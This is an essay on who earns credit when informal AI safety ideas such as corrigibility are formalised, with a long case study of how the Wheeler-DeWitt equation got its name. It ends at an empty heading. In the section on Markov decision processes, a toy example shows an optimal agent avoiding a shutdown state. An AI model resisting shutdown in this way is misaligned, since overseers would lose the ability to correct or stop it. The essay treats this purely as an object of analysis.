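# Who gets the credit when an informal AI safety idea is later formalised

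## What there is to take credit for: ideas, names, definitions and proofs

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Several of its central ideas were first stated informally, in ordinary words and often on an internet forum, without definitions precise enough to calculate or prove anything with. Other people later formalised them by giving each one a mathematical definition from which results follow. Whether the proposer or the formaliser deserves the credit depends a good deal on what counts as a contribution.

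Corrigibility is an AI system's willingness to let the people responsible for it correct it, change it or shut it down. Robert Miles suggested the word, but the concept came from earlier discussions at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that did mathematical research on the risks of advanced AI. So the question of who came up with corrigibility has two reasonable answers even before any mathematics is involved. In a comparable case from physics, Blum, Rickles and Thébault (2026) argue in *That Damned Equation* that an equation of quantum gravity was named after John Wheeler and Bryce DeWitt because they made it usable, since stating it was not a major achievement.

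### Six kinds of contribution

Suppose the idea is that a machine with a goal would have a reason to stop people from switching it off. Someone could contribute to that idea in at least six ways:

- State it. The proposer says in words that the machine would have such a reason, and gives the argument.
- Name it. A label lets other people search for the idea and argue about it, though whoever supplies the label may have had no part in the thinking.
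- List desiderata. A desideratum is a property that a satisfactory definition or design should have, for instance that the machine obeys a shutdown command and does not trick anyone into withholding one.
- Define it formally. This takes decisions that the informal version could leave open, such as what counts as a goal and what counts as resisting.
- Prove a result, for example that every machine of a certain kind resists shutdown, or that some particular design does not.
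- Show it in an experiment, by putting a real system in the situation and recording what it does.

One person may do several of these in a single paper, and in any order, but they are separate pieces of work. A small example from mathematics shows how the middle ones differ. Everyone understands an ordered pair (x, y) as two things, one of which comes first. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* recounts, the philosopher W. V. Quine reduced what anyone needs from the idea to one desideratum: if (x, y) = (z, w), then x = z and y = w. Kazimierz Kuratowski's definition says that (x, y) is the set {{x}, {x, y}}. The proof that it meets Quine's condition is short. The one thing that belongs to every member of the set is x, and y is the other thing found in those members, or x again if there is no other. Nobody's informal idea of a pair involved sets of sets, and other definitions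 meet the condition too. Three different people could easily have written the condition, the definition and the proof.

Academic publishers record who did what on a paper using the 14 roles in *CRediT role descriptors*, from the American standards body NISO. "Conceptualization" covers ideas, "methodology" includes the creation of models, and "investigation" covers experiments. "Formal analysis" is defined as the use of mathematical techniques on study data, which does not obviously include proofs, and no role covers naming. A larger problem is that publishers use the roles mainly to divide up the work on one article among its co-authors, whereas the proposer and the formaliser of an AI safety idea may be strangers working years apart.

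### The forms credit takes

In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton (1988) described recognition by one's peers as the currency of science and ranked its forms. At the top are eponyms, names that credit a person, when they cover a whole era ("Newtonian", "Darwinian"). The Nobel Prize ranks well below these. Next come thousands of lesser eponyms for laws, theorems and constants, along with medals, named chairs and membership of learned societies. The most common and basic form is other people using one's work and acknowledging it. Merton called a citation a "pellet of peer recognition", and a scientist's reputation builds up as citations accumulate.

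AI safety researchers rarely use the higher forms of credit, such as naming an idea after a person. "Corrigibility", "reward tampering" and "instrumental convergence" are not named after anyone. Disputes over priority (who deserves credit for being first) therefore tend to be about citations and sentences like "this concept was introduced by so-and-so". Those sentences are easy to get wrong, because "introduced" can refer to any of the six contributions.

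Authorship is also a form of credit, but it has stricter conditions. In *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) requires an author to meet four criteria: contributing substantially to the work's conception, design or data, helping to draft or critically review the text, approving the final version, and being accountable for the whole. A person who supplied only the idea meets just the first criterion and belongs in the acknowledgements, though the committee says that anyone who meets the first should get the chance to meet the others. These rules are for medical journals, and AI conferences have their own customs, but the same difficulty arises there. When a stranger formalises a five-year-old forum post, nobody thinks of inviting its writer to help draft the paper, so the writer can hope for a citation rather than authorship.

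### What formalising does to an idea

The standard account of this step comes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who called it "explication" and described it most fully in 1950. An explication replaces an inexact concept, the explicandum, with an exact one, the explicatum. Carnap set four requirements for the new concept, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

For Carnap, the new concept should resemble the old one closely enough to serve the same purposes, but the match need not be perfect. In his example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, the everyday concept of a fish once included whales, and biologists did better with a concept that left them out. The new concept should also be exact. Carnap did not define exactness precisely, but he sympathised with Arne Naess's proposal that one expression is more precise than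 another if it allows only some of the other's readings and no new ones. The concept should be fruitful, meaning that it figures in many laws if it is empirical, or in many theorems if it is logical or mathematical. Finally, it should be simple, though simplicity only decides between candidates that do equally well on the other criteria. The step from "warm" to "warmer than" to "25 degrees centigrade" is the kind of progress he had in mind.

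Two of these requirements, fruitfulness and resemblance, affect who gets credit. Fruitfulness is the formaliser's best argument, because there were no theorems before the definition and now there are some. Resemblance protects the proposer. If the definition departs from the original idea, the theorems are about something else, and the formaliser cannot claim to have settled the proposer's question.

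Formalising can also reveal a distinction that the informal version hid. Carnap found that scientists use "confirms" for two different concepts. In the first sense, evidence confirms a hypothesis if the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence is above some threshold. In the second, evidence confirms a hypothesis if it raises the probability of the hypothesis. Suppose a test result raises the probability of a rare disease from 1% to 10%. With a threshold of 50%, the result confirms the disease only in the second sense. Carl Hempel had shown that several plausible-looking assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap's distinction removes the paradox, because some of the assumptions hold for one concept and some for the other. Carnap admitted that he had mixed up the two concepts in parts of the first edition of his book. Work of this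 kind seems to be more than tidying up someone else's idea, because in a sense the informal version did not contain a single idea.

Peter Strawson made the best-known objection in 1963. He wrote that rules for using a scientific concept don't help someone puzzled by an everyday one, and that to offer such rules is "to change the subject". Carnap replied that many of the puzzles arise from the vagueness of ordinary language, so a sharper language shows there was no real problem. Both could be right about different cases, and a dispute between a proposer and a formaliser is often about which kind of case theirs is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on Carnap's view, an explication can be more or less useful for a purpose, but no explicatum is *the* correct one, and several can coexist. The first person to formalise an idea has therefore produced one definition of it, which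 a later and better one may replace.

A definition can be exact and still miss the idea behind it, as body mass index shows. The idea of obesity is that some people carry so much fat that it threatens their health. The definition divides weight in kilograms by the square of height in metres, and for people of European descent a result of 30 or more counts as obesity. A man 1.80 metres tall who weighs 97.5 kilograms scores 30.1, so he counts as obese whether the weight is fat or muscle. In examples published in The Lancet Diabetes & Endocrinology, one person scores 30.1 without excess fat, as many athletes do, and is diagnosed as obese. Another has excess fat but scores 28.2 and is not. Two more both score 36.2, but only one of them is ill.

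The formula for body mass index is exact and simple. It is also fruitful: *Definition and diagnostic criteria of clinical obesity* (2025), by 58 experts, recommends keeping it for screening and for studies of whole populations. For judging one person's health, the paper recommends measuring body fat directly or taking at least one other measurement, such as waist circumference, and then checking separately for illness. Above a score of 40, a doctor can simply assume excess fat. The formula does not match the idea of obesity closely enough in individual cases, and calculating it more precisely would not fix that.

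### Utility functions and Markov decision processes

Formal work on AI safety leans heavily on two pieces of mathematics. The simpler is the utility function, a rule U that gives every outcome a number, higher for better. When an agent cannot be sure what an action will lead to, it can weight each outcome's utility by its probability and add up the results, which gives the action's expected utility:

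EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

A robot that collects empty drink cans must choose between two corridors. The left corridor has a 50% chance of holding four cans and otherwise holds none, while the right corridor certainly holds one. If utility is the number of cans found, going left has an expected utility of 0.5 × 4 = 2 and going right has 1, so the robot goes left. With the same corridors but a utility of 1 for finding any cans and 0 for finding none, going left has an expected utility of 0.5 and going right has 1, so the robot goes right.

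A Markov decision process, or MDP, extends this to an agent that acts again and again. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action and not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value from a given starting state is the expected total of discounted rewards,

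V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …,

and an optimal policy is one whose value no other policy beats. The framework is very general. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, the actions range from setting the voltage on a robot arm's motors to deciding whether to go to graduate school.

The can-collecting robot is a stock example, and *Finite Markov Decision Processes (MDPs)* gives it just two states, a high battery and a low one. Suppose that searching uses up the battery, that a robot which waits in one place gets some cans from passers-by, and that the rewards are these:

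| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | 3 | low |
| high | wait | 2 | high |
| low | recharge | 0 | high |

The robot has a choice only when its battery is high, so there are two simple policies to compare. A robot that always searches collects rewards of 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, worth 3/(1 − γ²) from the high state. A robot that always waits collects 2 every time, worth 2/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, searching is worth about 15.8 and waiting 20, so waiting is optimal. With γ = 0.2, future rewards count for much less, and searching is optimal because it is worth 3.125 and waiting 2.5. The two policies tie at γ = 0.5.

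Anyone formalising an idea in this language has to build it from those few parts. To represent switching the robot off, for instance, one could add a third state, "off", which the robot never leaves and in which every reward is 0. The value of "off" is then 0, and with γ = 0.9 the high-battery state is worth 20, so an optimal robot that can choose between them stays on. This is a tiny theorem about avoiding shutdown, but it depends on the reward of 0. If "off" instead has a reward of 3 per step, its value becomes 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, and the same robot chooses to switch off. The mathematics is equally sound in both cases, and the formaliser has to argue in words which version applies to a real machine.

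### Where the ideas appeared

Merton observed that scientists secure their ownership of a result by publishing it, preferably in print that enters the archives. But much of the early thinking in AI safety appeared in places that academics do not treat as archives, such as LessWrong, a public discussion forum about reasoning and AI, and the Alignment Forum, a companion site for more technical work on making AI systems do what people intend. Posts on both carry a name and a date, which makes them good evidence of who said something first. However, they are not peer reviewed, and researchers who search only journals and conference proceedings will not find them.

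MIRI also issued its own reports, including one on corrigibility by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Stuart Armstrong. MIRI (2014) announced it on its blog on 18 October 2014 and called corrigibility "a new problem area". The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where Armstrong worked, lists the paper in its *Corrigibility* (2015) entry under the workshops of a 2015 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Anyone who cites the workshop version will therefore date the idea a year later than the report, and both dates are later than the conversations that came before.

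arXiv, a public archive where researchers post papers without peer review, is a middle ground between forums and conferences. Scholarly search engines index its papers and count citations to them, so moving a forum post there can help people cite an idea they would otherwise only remember. This takes work and does not always succeed. arXiv's moderators have rejected at least one forum post submitted as a PDF, saying it was a blog post. Some researchers do not think formal publication is worth the trouble. In the discussion under *Publish or perish*, an Alignment Forum post in favour of writing papers, one commenter reported doing two years of full-time alignment research without a peer-reviewed paper on the subject, and called the decision "not even a close call".

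## 1950 to 1967: how the Wheeler-DeWitt equation got its name

Physicists in the 1960s also passed ideas around informally. The Wheeler-DeWitt equation circulated in letters, notebooks and lectures for three years before a journal printed it in August 1967, and by then specialists had already quarrelled over whose it was. Blum and colleagues went back to those letters and notebooks for a May 2026 preprint, which will appear in a book two of them are editing. They wanted to explain why Wheeler and DeWitt got the credit for an equation that other people had written down in outline and could easily have written in full.

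### An equation several people could have written

Einstein's general relativity treats gravity as the curvature of space and time. Quantum mechanics describes a physical system by a wave function, which assigns a number to every configuration the system might have. For a single particle, the configuration is its position, and squaring the size of the number gives the probability density for finding the particle there. John Wheeler, a physicist at Princeton, wanted a wave function Ψ for gravity. Its configurations would be the possible shapes of all of space at one moment, which he called 3-geometries.

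In ordinary quantum mechanics, the Schrödinger equation uses the Hamiltonian H, the expression for a system's energy, to give the rate at which the wave function Ψ changes with time. In general relativity the time coordinate is an arbitrary label, so the Hamiltonian of a finite universe has to equal zero. Paul Dirac's general recipe for quantising theories like this turns the classical condition H = 0 into the condition HΨ = 0 on the wave function. He wrote an equation of that schematic form for gravity in 1959. Peter Bergmann, a former assistant of Einstein's who led a research group at Syracuse University, said he had proposed a Schrödinger equation for general relativity as early as 1950. Blum and colleagues think that from the late 1950s everyone in this small field could see where Dirac's recipe led.

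The details were available by 1962, when the Israeli physicist Asher Peres rewrote general relativity in what physicists call Hamilton-Jacobi form. In this form a single quantity S, which depends on the 3-geometry, contains everything about how space changes. Peres's equation, in modern notation, is

Gᵢⱼₖₗ (δS/δgᵢⱼ)(δS/δgₖₗ) − √g R = 0,

and the one that Bryce DeWitt, of the University of North Carolina, published in 1967 is

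(Gᵢⱼₖₗ δ²/δgᵢⱼδgₖₗ + √g R) Ψ = 0.

The gᵢⱼ are six numbers at each point of space that fix the distances around it, g is their determinant, and R is the curvature of space at that point. The symbol δ/δgᵢⱼ means the rate of change when gᵢⱼ varies at that point alone. The coefficient G depends only on the gᵢⱼ:

Gᵢⱼₖₗ = (1/2√g)(gᵢₖgⱼₗ + gᵢₗgⱼₖ − gᵢⱼgₖₗ).

(This is the version in DeWitt's paper. Blum and colleagues print √g where he has 1/√g.)

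One substitution turns Peres's equation into DeWitt's. In Hamilton-Jacobi theory, δS/δgᵢⱼ is the momentum of the gravitational field, and the standard way to quantise a theory is to replace each momentum with −i times a derivative that acts on the wave function. Peres's first term contains two momenta, so the substitution introduces a factor of (−i)² = −1 and gives −G δ²Ψ/δgδg − √g RΨ = 0. Multiplying by −1 gives DeWitt's equation.

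As Rovelli explains in *The strange equation of quantum gravity* (2015), Erwin Schrödinger had taken the same step for the hydrogen atom in 1926. For a particle of mass m and energy E moving along a line in a potential V, the classical equation

(1/2m)(dS/dx)² + V = E

becomes

−(ħ²/2m) d²ψ/dx² + Vψ = Eψ,

which is the Schrödinger equation found in every textbook. Doing the same for gravity was hardly a discovery by the 1960s, and DeWitt didn't present it as one. In a talk in February 1965 he told his audience that Dirac had "essentially written" the equation and that he himself had only replaced the momentum with a derivative.

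The substitution leaves open whether the derivatives act on G, which depends on the gᵢⱼ, as well as on Ψ. A version with one variable q and momentum p = −i d/dq shows why this matters. Classically, q²p² and pq²p are the same expression. But applied to a wave function ψ, q²p² gives −q²ψ″, while pq²p gives −q²ψ″ − 2qψ′. DeWitt had argued for an ordering of the type pq²p in 1952, but in October 1964 he told Wheeler that the whole issue was "a red herring". In 1967 he put all the derivatives on the right and said that the choice made no difference. He expected the discrepancies to disappear along with the other infinities that physicists routinely remove from such theories, although he could not prove it.

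### Wheeler's obstacle

A wave function is of little use until someone can get probabilities out of it, and probabilities have to add up to 1. For a particle on a line this means that

∫ |ψ(x, t)|² dx = 1

at every time t. Physicists call this normalising the wave function. The integral runs over positions and leaves time alone, since the particle must be somewhere at each moment. Integrating over time as well would add up a 1 for every moment and give infinity.

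Doing the same for gravity requires knowing which variable is time. Six numbers describe the geometry of space (the 3-geometry) at each point. Three of them reflect only the choice of coordinates. Two of the other three are supposed to be the gravitational field's independent variables, so the last must serve as time. In lectures at a French summer school in 1963, Wheeler explained that this split was the immediate obstacle, because nobody knew how to extract the time variable from the 3-geometry.

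Wheeler's notebooks show how much this bothered him. On a flight from Geneva to London on 9 May 1964, the physicist Bruno Zumino asked him what he was waiting for, since surely gravitation was all quantised. Wheeler replied that as far as he understood there were equations but no solutions, and that he did not know which questions to ask. The next day he wrote down what he thought was the source of the trouble: "over which part of function space to integrate?" By 29 May he had a normalisation integral with a subscript 2 to indicate that it should cover just two variables per point, but he still had no way to specify which two.

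### DeWitt's inner product

DeWitt saw that physicists had already dealt with a similar problem for a single particle. The Klein-Gordon equation describes a particle in special relativity, treats time and space alike, and contains a second derivative with respect to time. Its solutions come with an inner product, which is a rule that assigns a number to two quantum states and that physicists need in order to turn a wave function into probabilities. With a bar for complex conjugation, and leaving out constants, the rule is

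(φ₁, φ₂) = i ∫ (φ̄₁ ∂φ₂/∂t − (∂φ̄₁/∂t) φ₂) dx,

evaluated at one fixed time. The integral covers space only, and the answer is the same whichever time one picks.

The simplest example is a wave that does not vary in space and oscillates with positive frequency ω. If φ = exp(−iωt), then ∂φ/∂t = −iωφ and ∂φ̄/∂t = +iωφ̄, so the inner product of φ with itself is i(−iω − iω) = +2ω. If φ = exp(+iωt), the signs reverse and the result is −2ω. Since probabilities cannot be negative, the inner product cannot give probabilities in general.

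The Klein-Gordon rule assigns a mixture A exp(−iωt) + B exp(+iωt) the value 2ω(|A|² − |B|²), which is attractive because it does not change with time. The more obvious candidate, |φ|², can change with time. For the wave cos(ωt), it is cos²(ωt), which oscillates between 0 and 1. But the Klein-Gordon rule assigns zero to cos(ωt) and every other real wave. Physicists can avoid this difficulty for a free particle by keeping only waves of the exp(−iωt) type.

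DeWitt carried this construction over to gravity in *Quantum Theory of Gravity. I. The Canonical Theory* (1967). He treated the coefficient Gᵢⱼₖₗ as a rule for distances in the six-dimensional space of possible values of gᵢⱼ at a point. Under that rule, five directions behave like space and one behaves like time. The timelike direction is uniform expansion, in which every gᵢⱼ grows by the same factor. One can therefore integrate over a five-dimensional surface at each point and differentiate in the direction that crosses it:

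(Ψ₁, Ψ₂) = Z ∫ Ψ̄₁ ∏ₓ (dΣⁱʲ Gᵢⱼₖₗ D⃗ᵏˡ − D⃖ᵏˡ Gᵢⱼₖₗ dΣⁱʲ) Ψ₂.

Here D is −i δ/δgₖₗ, and its arrow points to the wave function it acts on. The product runs over all points x of space, dΣ is a piece of the surface, and Z is a constant. As in the particle case, the formula multiplies one wave function by the derivative of the other, then subtracts the same expression with the two wave functions swapped. Under suitable boundary conditions, the result does not depend on the choice of surface, just as the particle's inner product does not depend on time.

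DeWitt openly acknowledged the faults. The integral still includes the three variables per point that only reflect coordinates, so it is infinite, and he absorbed the infinity into Z. Negative probabilities also reappear. For a free particle, they can be removed by discarding half the waves, but this requires a time variable that runs from minus infinity to plus infinity. DeWitt's time variable measures the size of space, so it stops at zero. To see how serious this problem was, he worked through a drastically simplified model, a closed universe described by its radius and containing a clock. He built wave functions in that model that follow a nearly classical expansion and contraction, and argued that the negative probabilities did no damage there. He produced this calculation within three years of Wheeler's complaint that there were no solutions.

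### The letters and notebooks of 1964 and 1965

DeWitt sent Wheeler the equation and the inner product together in a letter of 19 June 1964, presenting them as an answer to Wheeler's question about what to integrate over. On 8 August the two men met at Raleigh-Durham airport, where Wheeler was between flights. Wheeler's notes from the meeting contain only the inner product. By 14 October he was calling the equation the "DeWitt equation" in his notebook, and when he presented it that month he told his audience that it was to gravity what the Klein-Gordon equation is to a single particle. The order of events fits Blum and colleagues' account well, since Wheeler recorded a problem in May, received a solution in June, and wrote it down in August.

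A report to the US Office of Naval Research, which began funding DeWitt's group in December 1964, gives some further support. *Observables and Hamilton-Jacobi approaches to general relativity. I. The Earlier History* (Salisbury 2021) quotes a passage from the report in which DeWitt, writing about himself in the third person, described both the equation and the inner product. He wrote that the work had made it possible for the first time to discuss several fundamental issues "in concrete form", above all gravitational collapse. Blum and colleagues take this to mean that DeWitt thought the inner product made the difference. That is plausible, but DeWitt credits the equation and the inner product together in the passage, and people writing to their funders have reasons to make their work sound new.

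On 6 October 1965, Bergmann wrote privately to Wheeler to object to the name "DeWitt equation", which he had heard Wheeler was using. Bergmann wrote that he had proposed applying the Schrödinger equation to general relativity in 1950, before DeWitt worked on the subject full time, and that DeWitt had got the idea from him. DeWitt, he wrote, "can hardly be credited with having originated it". He also pointed to Peres's paper. But he acknowledged that he had not pursued the idea, because he thought more fundamental questions were still open.

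Wheeler scribbled his reaction on the letter. He had phoned Charles Misner, a former student who also worked on quantum gravity, on 18 October. Wheeler wrote that many people had been involved with the equation, "though none had DeWitt's inner product". Misner suggested an acronym made from the names of all the contributors.

This note is the most direct evidence that anyone at the time thought the inner product was the reason for the credit. It is good evidence because Wheeler wrote it for himself within days of the dispute. But it is very short, and its grammar leaves unclear whether Wheeler or Misner made the remark, though Blum and colleagues attribute it to Misner. Either way, it came from Wheeler's side in answer to a complaint, when both men had a motive to look for something Bergmann had not done. Misner's proposed remedy was to share the name more widely, which suggests he didn't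 think the inner product settled who deserved credit.

The resentment was mutual. Salisbury, a student of Bergmann's, reports a witness's account of a confrontation in Trieste in 1971 in which DeWitt accused Bergmann of not giving others credit.

### What people remembered later

Both namesakes told the story again in the 1990s, and their versions differ. At a conference in Jerusalem in 1997, DeWitt recalled that Wheeler had phoned him in the early sixties and asked to meet at the airport. DeWitt had recently read Peres's paper and found it easy to follow Schrödinger's example and write down a wave equation. He showed this to Wheeler along with an inner product, and Wheeler "got tremendously excited" and began to lecture about it everywhere.

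In *Interview of John Wheeler by Kenneth W. Ford* (1994), an oral history for the American Institute of Physics, Wheeler recalled that his Princeton colleague Valentine Bargmann had explained Peres's work to him. He thought the Wheeler-DeWitt equation should carry Bargmann's name alongside his own, in place of DeWitt's.

Peres is central to both stories, but he has a smaller part in the notebooks. When Wheeler tried to write a quantum equation in May 1964, he represented the momentum as a derivative with respect to the 3-geometry as a whole, which is much vaguer than the derivatives in Peres's paper. DeWitt's 1967 paper cites Peres, but it derives the Hamilton-Jacobi equation late instead of starting from it. Blum and colleagues suspect that Wheeler and DeWitt partly reconstructed the story with hindsight. If so, Peres's equation shows how close the field was to the finished formula, whether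 or not anyone started from it.

The best-known version of the airport story, told by Rovelli, a founder of loop quantum gravity, leaves out the inner product and dates the meeting to 1965. In it, DeWitt arrived with Peres's equation and mumbled something about doing what Schrödinger had done, and Wheeler immediately declared that they had found the equation of quantum gravity. Rovelli had given much the same account in *Notes for a brief history of quantum gravity* (2000). Wheeler's notes date the meeting to August 1964, seven weeks after DeWitt's letter, so the equation cannot have been news to Wheeler at the airport.

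People's memories also differ about what the two men called the equation:

| Source | Wheeler's name for it | DeWitt's name for it |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeler's notebook, 1964 | DeWitt equation | |
| Karel Kuchař, 1973 | Einstein-Schrödinger equation | |
| Rovelli, 2000 | DeWitt equation | Einstein-Schrödinger equation |
| Rovelli, 2015 | Einstein-Schrödinger equation | Wheeler equation, or "that damn equation" |

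Wheeler may well have used different names at different times. Unusually for a priority dispute, neither man seems to have pushed for the name that stuck. Rovelli reports in his earlier history that DeWitt gave in and used the name at a conference in 1988.

### Did Wheeler's fame fix the name?

A simpler explanation than the inner product is that Wheeler was famous, lectured constantly, and promoted the equation wherever he went. Famous scientists tend to get more than their share of credit, which Merton called the Matthew effect. In *Quantum Gravity, Yesterday and Today* (2008), a talk published after his death, DeWitt himself described Wheeler as "the real driving force" behind the equation. Even Bergmann's complaint was about what Wheeler had been saying in public.

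This explanation works best for Wheeler's half of the name. The inner product was DeWitt's, so it cannot by itself explain why the equation also carries Wheeler's name. Blum and colleagues argue that Wheeler supplied the physical interpretation, in which the wave function is defined on a space of 3-geometries, and that this helped make the equation something people could reason with. DeWitt's 1967 paper partly supports them. He described the paper as the direct outcome of conversations in which Wheeler kept asking about the structure of the space on which the wave function is defined. Still, posing a question and publicising the answer are different contributions from giving a definition, and it is hard to tell how much of Wheeler's share of the credit rests on each.

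Fame explains DeWitt's half of the name much less well. Dirac was at least as famous as Wheeler and had written the schematic equation first. Bergmann was well established and had claimed the idea. If Wheeler's lectures alone had decided the matter, one would expect a "Wheeler equation", yet Wheeler spent the autumn of 1964 calling it DeWitt's. He must have had a reason for picking DeWitt from all those who "had to do with it", and his notes suggest it was the inner product. The two explanations could easily both be right, since the inner product may have persuaded Wheeler to credit DeWitt, and Wheeler may then have persuaded everyone else.

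A name sticks because hundreds of people use it, but the surviving documents record the thoughts of only a few. Kuchař, a specialist, did explain his choice in print in 1973, but he made a joke of it. He wrote that he avoided "Einstein-Schrödinger" because he could not think of two physicists who would have objected more strenuously to quantising gravity, and that he used "Wheeler-DeWitt" because he was not Wheeler. He did not mention the inner product. Blum and colleagues call their account an explanatory hypothesis and conclude only that the inner product was "at least part of the reason" for the credit.

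### Rigour for physicists and for mathematicians

Blum and colleagues distinguish two standards of rigour to explain how DeWitt's work can count as rigorous even though his inner product produces infinities and negative probabilities. Mathematicians want every object to have an unambiguous definition and every claim to have a proof, and they regard speculative work as unfinished until someone provides them. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn described this division of labour in 1993. Physicists' rigour depends on whether working physicists accept an expression as clear enough to think and calculate with. It changes over time and can differ between small communities. By that standard DeWitt removed an obstacle, since Wheeler and others could now say what they were integrating over and try it out on a simple universe.

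The equation did not meet the mathematicians' standard in 1967, and in its original form it still doesn't. It takes two derivatives at the same point of space, and Rovelli explains that squaring such objects generally produces infinities. He believes that loop quantum gravity has since supplied well-defined versions, but according to the 2026 history, the original equation probably has no precise version.

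Sixty years later, physicists are also still trying to replace the inner product that DeWitt gave them as a starting point. *Time and causality in quantum gravity* (2026) counts the lack of an appropriate one as a major difficulty, and *The Disordered Universe 2025* (2026) repeats DeWitt's own diagnosis that the Klein-Gordon rule gives a result that is constant but can be negative. *Boundary conditions and Hilbert spaces in no-roll quantum cosmology* (2026) points out that the rule gives zero for the no-boundary wave function, a well-known proposal for the state of the universe, because that function is real, like cos(ωt). For one simplified model of gravity, *Probability measures for de Sitter JT gravity* (2026) concludes that a consistent inner product of this kind appears impossible. In *Quo Vadis Wheeler–DeWitt Time?*, the philosophers Bamonti, Cinti and Sanchioni (2025) question how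 far the analogy with the Klein-Gordon equation can help to identify time.

DeWitt preferred an approach to quantum gravity that keeps space and time on an equal footing, and in 1997 he said the Wheeler-DeWitt equation belonged in "the dustbin of history". In his posthumous talk he objected that it violates the spirit of relativity by slicing spacetime into separate spaces. Peres also turned against the equation, arguing in *Critique of the Wheeler-DeWitt equation* that its solutions are frozen in time and so fail to reproduce the motions of the classical theory. He proposed choosing one variable as a clock before quantising the rest.

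Not everyone in the field accepted at the time that DeWitt had removed the main obstacle. Bergmann's group at Syracuse insisted that a quantum theory should use only quantities that do not depend on any choice of space or time coordinates. A 3-geometry depends on how one slices spacetime, so no inner product on 3-geometries would have satisfied them. Arthur Komar, Bergmann's close collaborator, objected in 1971 that the average geometry and momentum calculated from a solution would not satisfy Einstein's equations. DeWitt had met the standard of Wheeler's circle, which was also the circle that spread the equation's name.

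### Cases where the informal user kept the name

If credit simply went to whoever made an idea mathematically precise, some famous names in physics would be different. The Dirac delta function δ(x) is zero everywhere except at x = 0, and yet the area under it is 1. Its use is to pick out single values:

∫ δ(x − a) f(x) dx = f(a).

No ordinary function can do this, because a function that is zero everywhere except at one point has zero area under it. Other people had used similar objects long before Dirac, but his 1930 textbook made this one a standard tool of quantum theory. The mathematician John von Neumann complained that it was "improper" and had contradictory properties. Laurent Schwartz solved the problem in the 1940s with his theory of distributions, in which δ is a rule that takes a smooth function f and returns the number f(0). One can calculate with such rules without contradiction.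 Physicists kept calling it the Dirac delta function after Schwartz defined it.

Richard Feynman's path integral is a similar case. To find the probability that a particle goes from one place to another, physicists add up a contribution exp(iS/ħ) from every path it could take, where S is a number that classical mechanics assigns to the path. This requires a way to measure how much room a set of paths occupies, and the usual notion of volume doesn't work in a space with infinitely many dimensions. In n dimensions, a cube with sides of length 2 has volume 2ⁿ, and one with sides of length ½ has volume 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the first volume goes to infinity and the second to zero. Cécile DeWitt-Morette, a mathematical physicist and Bryce DeWitt's wife, first worked on the problem in 1951 and was still publishing on it in 2010. Meanwhile, Feynman had used his method to calculate the Lamb shift, a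 small displacement of hydrogen's energy levels, and the path integral kept his name.

These cases are evidence against the general rule that the formaliser gets the credit, but they fit what Blum and colleagues say about Wheeler and DeWitt. Physicists could already calculate with the delta function and the path integral, so the later mathematics removed no obstacle they cared about. But they could not do much with HΨ = 0 until someone told them how to normalise Ψ.

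DeWitt missed out in another naming, which fits the same explanation. Calculations in quantum gravity go wrong unless one adds contributions from fictitious particles called ghosts. Feynman found this for the simplest cases, and DeWitt worked out most of the general theory from 1964 onwards. The ghosts are nevertheless named after Ludvig Faddeev and Victor Popov, which the physicist Martinus Veltman called somewhat illogical in 1974. Rovelli suggests that their method caught on because it was technically simpler than DeWitt's combinatorics and easier to picture geometrically. Bad luck may also have contributed. DeWitt lost his Air Force grant in 1966 and could not pay the *Physical Review*'s publication fees, and he recalled that this delayed his paper on the ghosts by more than a year.

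### Four conditions

Finding the Wheeler-DeWitt pattern in another field requires deciding which features of the case matter. The airport clearly doesn't, but comparing the case with those of the delta function and the path integral suggests four conditions that do.

1. The bare statement was already available. Dirac's equation of 1959 and Peres's of 1962 establish this here. Without it, DeWitt's credit would be the ordinary kind that goes to whoever says something first, and there would be nothing to explain.

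2. A known obstacle blocked the statement's use. Physicists using the delta function and the path integral faced no such obstacle, which is why Schwartz and DeWitt-Morette did not displace the earlier names. The obstacle also has to be on record before the solution, as Wheeler's was in May 1964. Otherwise it is too easy for a formaliser, or a historian, to decide afterwards that whatever the formaliser did was what the field had been waiting for.

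3. Someone removed the obstacle to the field's own standard. The solution need not satisfy mathematicians, and it need not last. But someone other than its author has to have accepted it and worked with it, and if the field has more than one camp, it matters which camp did so.

4. Contemporaries gave that step as the reason for credit. This is what separates the pattern from the Matthew effect, and from cases in which a formaliser gets the credit by publishing in a better place. Recollections from thirty years later count for little, as Wheeler's and DeWitt's show. It is also the condition that the original case meets least securely, since the evidence for it is one handwritten note and, less directly, a report to a funder.

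## 1957 to 2003: what sociologists and mathematicians said about credit

Complaints like the one Bergmann sent Wheeler are common in science. In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), Merton reviewed several centuries of them, including Newton's quarrels with Leibniz over the calculus and with Robert Hooke over optics and gravitation. Merton thought vanity did not adequately explain these disputes, because modest people got into them too, and the loudest participants were often friends or compatriots with nothing to gain. His explanation was that scientists give their results away when they publish them, and the only property they keep in a result is other people's recognition that they produced it. Withholding that recognition therefore seems to break a rule, and bystanders become indignant.

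Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, blamed the same emphasis on originality for secrecy in the early stages of research and for papers published prematurely to stake a claim. Science also expects humility, so scientists tend to deny that they care about priority. Merton's rule of thumb was that a biography that announces its subject's indifference to priority will probably describe a priority fight within a few pages. One book on the surgeon William Halsted quotes a colleague who called him "overmodest" and indifferent to such matters. About twenty pages later, the book includes a letter in which Halsted says he anticipated all of another man's work on cocaine as an anaesthetic by five or six years.

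### Discoveries made more than once

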